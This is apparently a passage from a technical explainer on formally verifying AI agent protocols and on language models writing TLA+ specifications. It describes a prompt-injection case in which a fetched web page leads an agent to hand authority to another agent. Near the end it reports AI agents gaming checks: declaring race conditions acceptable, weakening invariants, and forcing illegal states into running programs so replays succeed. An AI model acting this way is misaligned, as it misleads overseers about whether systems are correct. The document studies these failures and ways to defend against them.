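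When the specification never mentions a rule, TLC finds little that a careful reader would miss. For example, if no step revokes a credential, the invariant about closed sessions is bound to fail. Zheng and colleagues reply that the trace shows the bad state is reachable, and that they can replay it against real software. The results also become outdated quickly. Their paper predates the July 2026 revision of MCP, which stopped keeping memory between calls, so the session fault now takes a slightly different form.

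Model checking is more useful when agents combine protocols. Suppose an agent uses an MCP server to fetch a web page containing hidden instructions to delegate a task over A2A. The bridge between the two protocols passes the instructions on, and another agent gains authority that the user never granted. Each message is valid, and neither protocol makes anyone responsible for the combination. Zheng and colleagues checked 43 security obligations across eight protocol pairings and found counterexamples to 30.

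The proportion of obligations that fail depends heavily on which ones the researchers write down. In *AgentRFC*, 20 of 21 failed. The formal models are also small, with at most 12 operations and four agents, so counterexamples are more informative than passes.

*A2ABreak* (2026) used a language model to turn A2A's specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. It found 11 new vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit while following the specification. The method's precision was 73.3% in expert review, which would match 11 confirmed findings out of 15. A language model given the same specification without the state machine produced no confirmed findings.

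### Payments and mandates

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines four protocols that agents use to make payments. It uses Tamarin, a prover for security protocols that can handle any number of simultaneous sessions. The analysis treats the agent as untrusted, as in the volume's specification, so the agent may choose the wrong service, change the amount or repeat a request.

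The x402 protocol builds a retry into every purchase. The server answers the first request with the price, and the client sends the request again with a signed payment. The server, or a company acting for it, then verifies and settles the payment. Developers reported more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period.

Many of the properties that Jiang and colleagues checked have this form:

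Effect(γ) at time i ⇒ there is a time j < i with Requirements(γ) at j

Here γ is the context, such as the merchant, the amount and the order. For example, a service can deliver something only after a payment for that same thing. A second delivery for one payment would also satisfy the formula, so the researchers separately checked that a credential can't take effect more than once. They also confirmed that each model could reach the relevant payment or delivery, because a model in which nobody ever pays would pass these checks trivially.

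Of the 86 cases analyzed, 46 reproduced known problems or served as calibration, and 40 were new inconsistencies. Many violations appeared only with retries, simultaneous sessions or reusable credentials. For each violation, the team added the smallest missing rule to the model and proved that the property then held. They backed ten representative findings with working attacks or other demonstrations, but withheld some details while developers worked on fixes.

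In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), these problems closely resemble those in the volume example. A user gives an agent signed authorisations called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists the protocol's security requirements. A mandate for a specific purchase must include a digest of the checkout (a short code computed from the checkout's contents), much as the approval in the volume example names version 7. If the contents change, the digest no longer matches.

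Each such mandate must also authorise only one execution, which a signature can't ensure. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that AP2's signatures, key binding and expiry times establish that a mandate is genuine, unaltered and unexpired. A copy passes the same tests. To refuse copies, the payment service has to check each mandate against those it has already accepted and record it in one atomic step, as it would with an idempotency key.

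## Specifications and proofs written by AI

Most owners never specify their services formally because the work takes too long and few people know how to do it. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) concede in *Software is Infrastructure* that mathematical reasoning about software appears to take a lot of time and skill, and they report that most of their students don't see why it is worth the trouble. AI can now save much of the time and skill needed, but someone must still decide what the specification should require.

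### How well AI writes TLA+

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, ask language models to write a TLA+ model of existing code, a task that they say takes experts months to years. The benchmark has eleven systems, including a 213-line lock and 5,360 lines of leader-election code in ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. It scores each attempt in four stages:

- **Syntax:** whether the TLA+ parser accepts the model, with partial credit for actions that parse separately.
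- **Runtime:** the share of the model's actions that TLC executes without an error.
- **Conformance:** the share of the code's logged actions that the model reproduces.
- **Invariants:** the share of expert-written invariants that hold in the model.

The current version of SysMoBench gives the first two stages 15% of the total each and the last two 35% each.

In 2025 every language model tested could handle the lock. On Etcd's version of the Raft protocol, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance stage when working directly from the code, and it scored 8%. In May 2026 the benchmark's team published new results for eleven language models through SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. Syntax scores were mostly near 100%, but the leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Gemini 3.1 had the best invariant score, 81%.

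Many of the errors came from copying textbooks. In ZooKeeper, a server keeps only the latest vote from each of its peers. Claude Sonnet's specification kept every vote, as many published ones do, and so reached states that real servers never enter. Its modeled server also rejected messages from a later election round, whereas a real server first moves to that round and then processes the message.

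The same team built Specula, the system of coding agents that writes models and compares them with logs. Cheng and colleagues tested it on five further systems, using SysMoBench's scoring:

| What wrote the models | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% | 81% |
| The same, with TLA+ tools | 82% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
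| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 51% | 17% | 47% |

The benchmark and the winning tool come from overlapping teams, so the number of bugs found is better evidence than the benchmark scores. On these five systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the two plain agents found two and three despite scoring above 80%. The plain agents' models often left out the details that contained the bugs. Across all 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, and developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 the team reported.

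Results are much worse when a language model has only an English description and a single attempt. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models this way on 100 systems. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ for 87% of the systems, but its specifications passed the model checker for only 16% of the systems. Many failures came from mismatched names. A specification of a clock failed partly because it called its main formula `Spec` where the grader's configuration file used `HC`. When the prompt supplied the names, the pass rate rose to 26%.

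Some of the passes were also worthless. Of the 30 passing specifications from the three strongest models, nine never left their starting state and another nine checked only the types of their variables.

An owner who won't send a confidential design to an outside company has weaker models to choose from. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that users can download. With the best style of prompt, their specifications passed the model checker in 8.6% of runs. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained specially for TLA+ that solved 9 of 30 problems.

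According to *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and the specifications that beginners write with AI are not good.

### Helwer's argument about cheap proof

In August 2026 Andrew Helwer, who has written a guide to building a model checker for TLA+, argued in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* that the main economic case for model checking may be gone. TLA+ users used to choose between putting great effort into a proof and putting about 20% of that effort into model checking, which gave perhaps 80% of the confidence. But proofs about systems need many tedious steps and little deep mathematics, and automated provers improved greatly in the summer of 2026. Users can now pay for a decent chance of a complete proof, though it will probably be "incomprehensible".

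Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests whether language models can write mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. By 29 October, four models had scored 100%. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about six minutes and cost $0.56 per problem. Proofs about a large service may cost more because they also need the right inductive invariant.

Helwer adds that checkers like TLC, which visit states one by one, have been technically obsolete since symbolic checkers arrived in the 1990s. Checkers like TLC survived because any software engineer can understand breadth-first search. Symbolic checkers are harder to predict, and a small edit can turn a check that took less than a second into one that never finishes. Helwer doubts that being easy to understand will be enough to keep TLC relevant. Thinking clearly about a design will still be valuable, and real code will still have to be tested against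 it. Helwer wants testing tools that can push an unmodified program into a chosen state, save that state and return to it, but no complete open-source version exists yet.

The argument is convincing for a finished, correct design. It is weaker while the design is still wrong, because engineers then need to know what to change. TLC's trace for the faulty volume has five steps, and anyone who knows the service can see that the write came between the check and the deletion. Short traces are common in larger systems too. Breadth-first search found 187 of Specula's bugs, with a median trace of nine steps, and nine in ten had 18 steps or fewer. In GCC's library for parallel programs, people needed only an hour and a half to review and confirm two bugs, one of them at least five years old.

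A failed proof attempt is less useful, because the service may be faulty or the prover may have missed a lemma. In the railway study that used Dafny, engineers needed a model checker's traces to understand the later failures. An AI prover could also produce a trace, since a trace is the simplest disproof of an invariant. The advantage therefore comes from short counterexamples rather than from TLC in particular.

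Once the design has settled, a proof can cover any number of callers. People who trust the program that checked the proof don't have to read it, but someone still has to read the specification and the property being proved.

### Three wrong specifications that pass

TLC and a prover both check a specification against a property. If the specification describes the wrong service, or the property leaves something out, a harmful service can pass both checks. The repaired volume, with its atomic deletion, shows how easily this happens.

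Suppose an AI writes every action correctly but leaves `Approve` out of `Next`. `appr` then stays at 0 while `ver` starts at 1, so the guard on deletion never holds. With versions limited to three, TLC finds 9 states instead of 22 and reports that `NoLoss` holds, which is true only because no volume is ever deleted. A generated proof of `NoLoss` would also be valid but useless for the same reason.

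In another case, the real service lets agents restore an old snapshot, but the specification has no such action. Suppose that restoring a snapshot also resets the version number:

| Step | `ver` | `snap` | `appr` | Contents of the volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 7 | 7 | 0 | draft A |
| An agent writes | 8 | 7 | 0 | draft B |
| An agent takes a snapshot | 8 | 8 | 0 | draft B |
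| A human approves deletion | 8 | 8 | 8 | draft B |
| An agent restores version 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | draft A |
| An agent writes | 8 | 8 | 8 | draft C |
| An agent deletes the volume | 8 | 8 | 8 | none |

All three numbers match, so the service allows the deletion and draft C is lost. `NoLoss` is true even in the last row, because it compares version numbers rather than contents. If the author adds the missing action, TLC reports a fault in `TypeOK` rather than `NoLoss`, because the newest snapshot has a higher number than the volume after the restoration. The fix is to give the restored contents a new number, 9, which makes restoring a snapshot an ordinary write.

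The third mistake is checking a property that omits approval. An AI might interpret the owner's request as "never lose data", use `snap = ver` as the guard on deletion, and check only `NoLoss`. Any agent can then take a snapshot and delete the volume without asking a human, and TLC reports no error because no data is lost.

### Testing the specification itself

One quick test is to claim that a desired outcome is impossible and see whether TLC disagrees:

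```
StillLive == status = "live"
```

For the correct specification, TLC should report that this "invariant" fails and print a trace with a snapshot, an approval and a deletion. If `StillLive` holds, nobody can ever delete a volume, which immediately exposes the missing `Approve`. The trace is worth reading even when the test succeeds. If the specification doesn't require approval, the trace contains only a snapshot and a deletion, and an engineer may notice that no human approved the deletion.

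Another test is to break the specification on purpose, as railway researchers did with the Helensvale control table. The next table uses `NoLoss` and a property for human consent:

```
Consent == (status = "deleted") => (appr = ver)
```

| Deliberate change | `NoLoss` alone | `NoLoss` and `Consent` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove `appr = ver` from `Delete` | fails | fails |
| Replace it with `snap = ver` | passes | fails |
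| Remove `status = "live"` from `Write` | fails | fails |
| Remove `status = "live"` from `Snapshot` | passes | passes |

Removing the guard `appr = ver` doesn't reveal that `Consent` is missing, because the guard also protects the data, so `NoLoss` fails anyway. Replacing it with the weaker guard in the second row does reveal this. A useful set of changes therefore includes weakening guards as well as removing them.

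In the last row, both properties pass because a snapshot after deletion changes none of the variables. In the real service, the same call might replace a good copy with an empty file. The specification can't show this because it doesn't record what a snapshot contains.

A test of whether a passing result is meaningful should change the specification's guards and keep the property. Bisharat and colleagues instead describe a test that replaces the invariants of passing specifications with `TRUE` and counts a result as meaningful if TLC then fails. Weakening an invariant shouldn't make a passing check fail, so the 1.7% score they report is hard to interpret.

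Testing reachability and breaking guards cannot reveal an action missing from the specification, such as restoring a snapshot. Production logs can reveal the omission if they record a restoration, because it will match no action in the specification. A storage engineer who reads the list of actions may also notice that it is missing.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the French company CLEARSY combines AI drafting with expert review. Claude has drafted 82 rules for checking the track data that trains use under Europe's common signalling system. One rule requires neighbouring beacons in a group to be at least five metres apart. A solver applies the rules to the data, people review every rule, and a deliberately faulty data set tests whether the rules catch mistakes. CLEARSY hasn't yet published the results of the human review,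 so the error rate of the drafts is unknown.

For 22 of those rules, reviewers can compare the formula with a clause in a published standard. The volume's owner has no such standard, but can ask experts, who don't need to know TLA+, to judge short sequences of calls before they see the specification. For example, an expert could be asked whether the service should allow a deletion after a snapshot, an approval, a write and a second snapshot. If the expert says no and TLC finds that the specification allows that deletion, the specification is wrong.

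### When one language model writes everything

Suppose a language model reads "a human must approve the deletion" and takes it to mean approval for the volume rather than for a particular version of it. It writes a service that stores a yes-or-no approval flag, a specification with the same flag, and a property that every deleted volume has the flag set. Acting as the agent, it takes a snapshot of version 7, gets an approval, writes version 8, takes another snapshot and deletes the volume.

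The logs match the specification, and TLC finds no violation. If someone removes the test of the flag, TLC reports a violation. But the human agreed to delete version 7 and never saw version 8. Every check has compared one part of the language model's work with another, so a misunderstanding common to both parts goes unnoticed.

Having the same language model make the calls matters less, because the specification already allows for any caller. It does weaken tests, though, because an agent with the same misunderstanding will report the deletion of version 8 as a success.

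Specula comes close to this situation because one language model writes the specifications, invariants and logging, though not the code under test. The model cited code or comments as evidence for 87% of the invariants and documentation or literature for only 20%. Invariants taken from code can expose places where the code is inconsistent, but they are much less likely to show that the code consistently does something its owner never wanted.

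Specula also revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems. In one network operating system, its invariant that a link's two gateways are never both on standby needed four revisions because TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions. An agent that can change a specification in this way can also change it to permit a real fault. Computer Things, a newsletter by an experienced TLA+ user, describes an AI agent that often responded to a race condition by declaring race conditions acceptable or by adding an assumption that they never happen.

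Specula guards against this by requiring evidence for each revision and by replaying violations on the real program. However, when Specula ran on the weaker Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage, and in six cases the agent forced an illegal state into the running program to make the replay succeed. Opus 4.8 did not do this.

Using a different language model for the specification may help, but different models can make the same mistakes. In *TLA+-Bench*, at least two of the three strongest models had the same outcome on 85 of the 100 systems. Many of those outcomes were mismatched names, so this is only weak evidence that models misunderstand requirements in the same way.

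A better safeguard is to let only people change the properties. An AI can then rewrite the service and its actions repeatedly, and TLC or a prover can check each version against the same properties. People also need to control what each action means in the real world. `Consent` would still pass if the AI changed the service to approve every new snapshot automatically, because nothing in the specification requires a human to take the `Approve` step.
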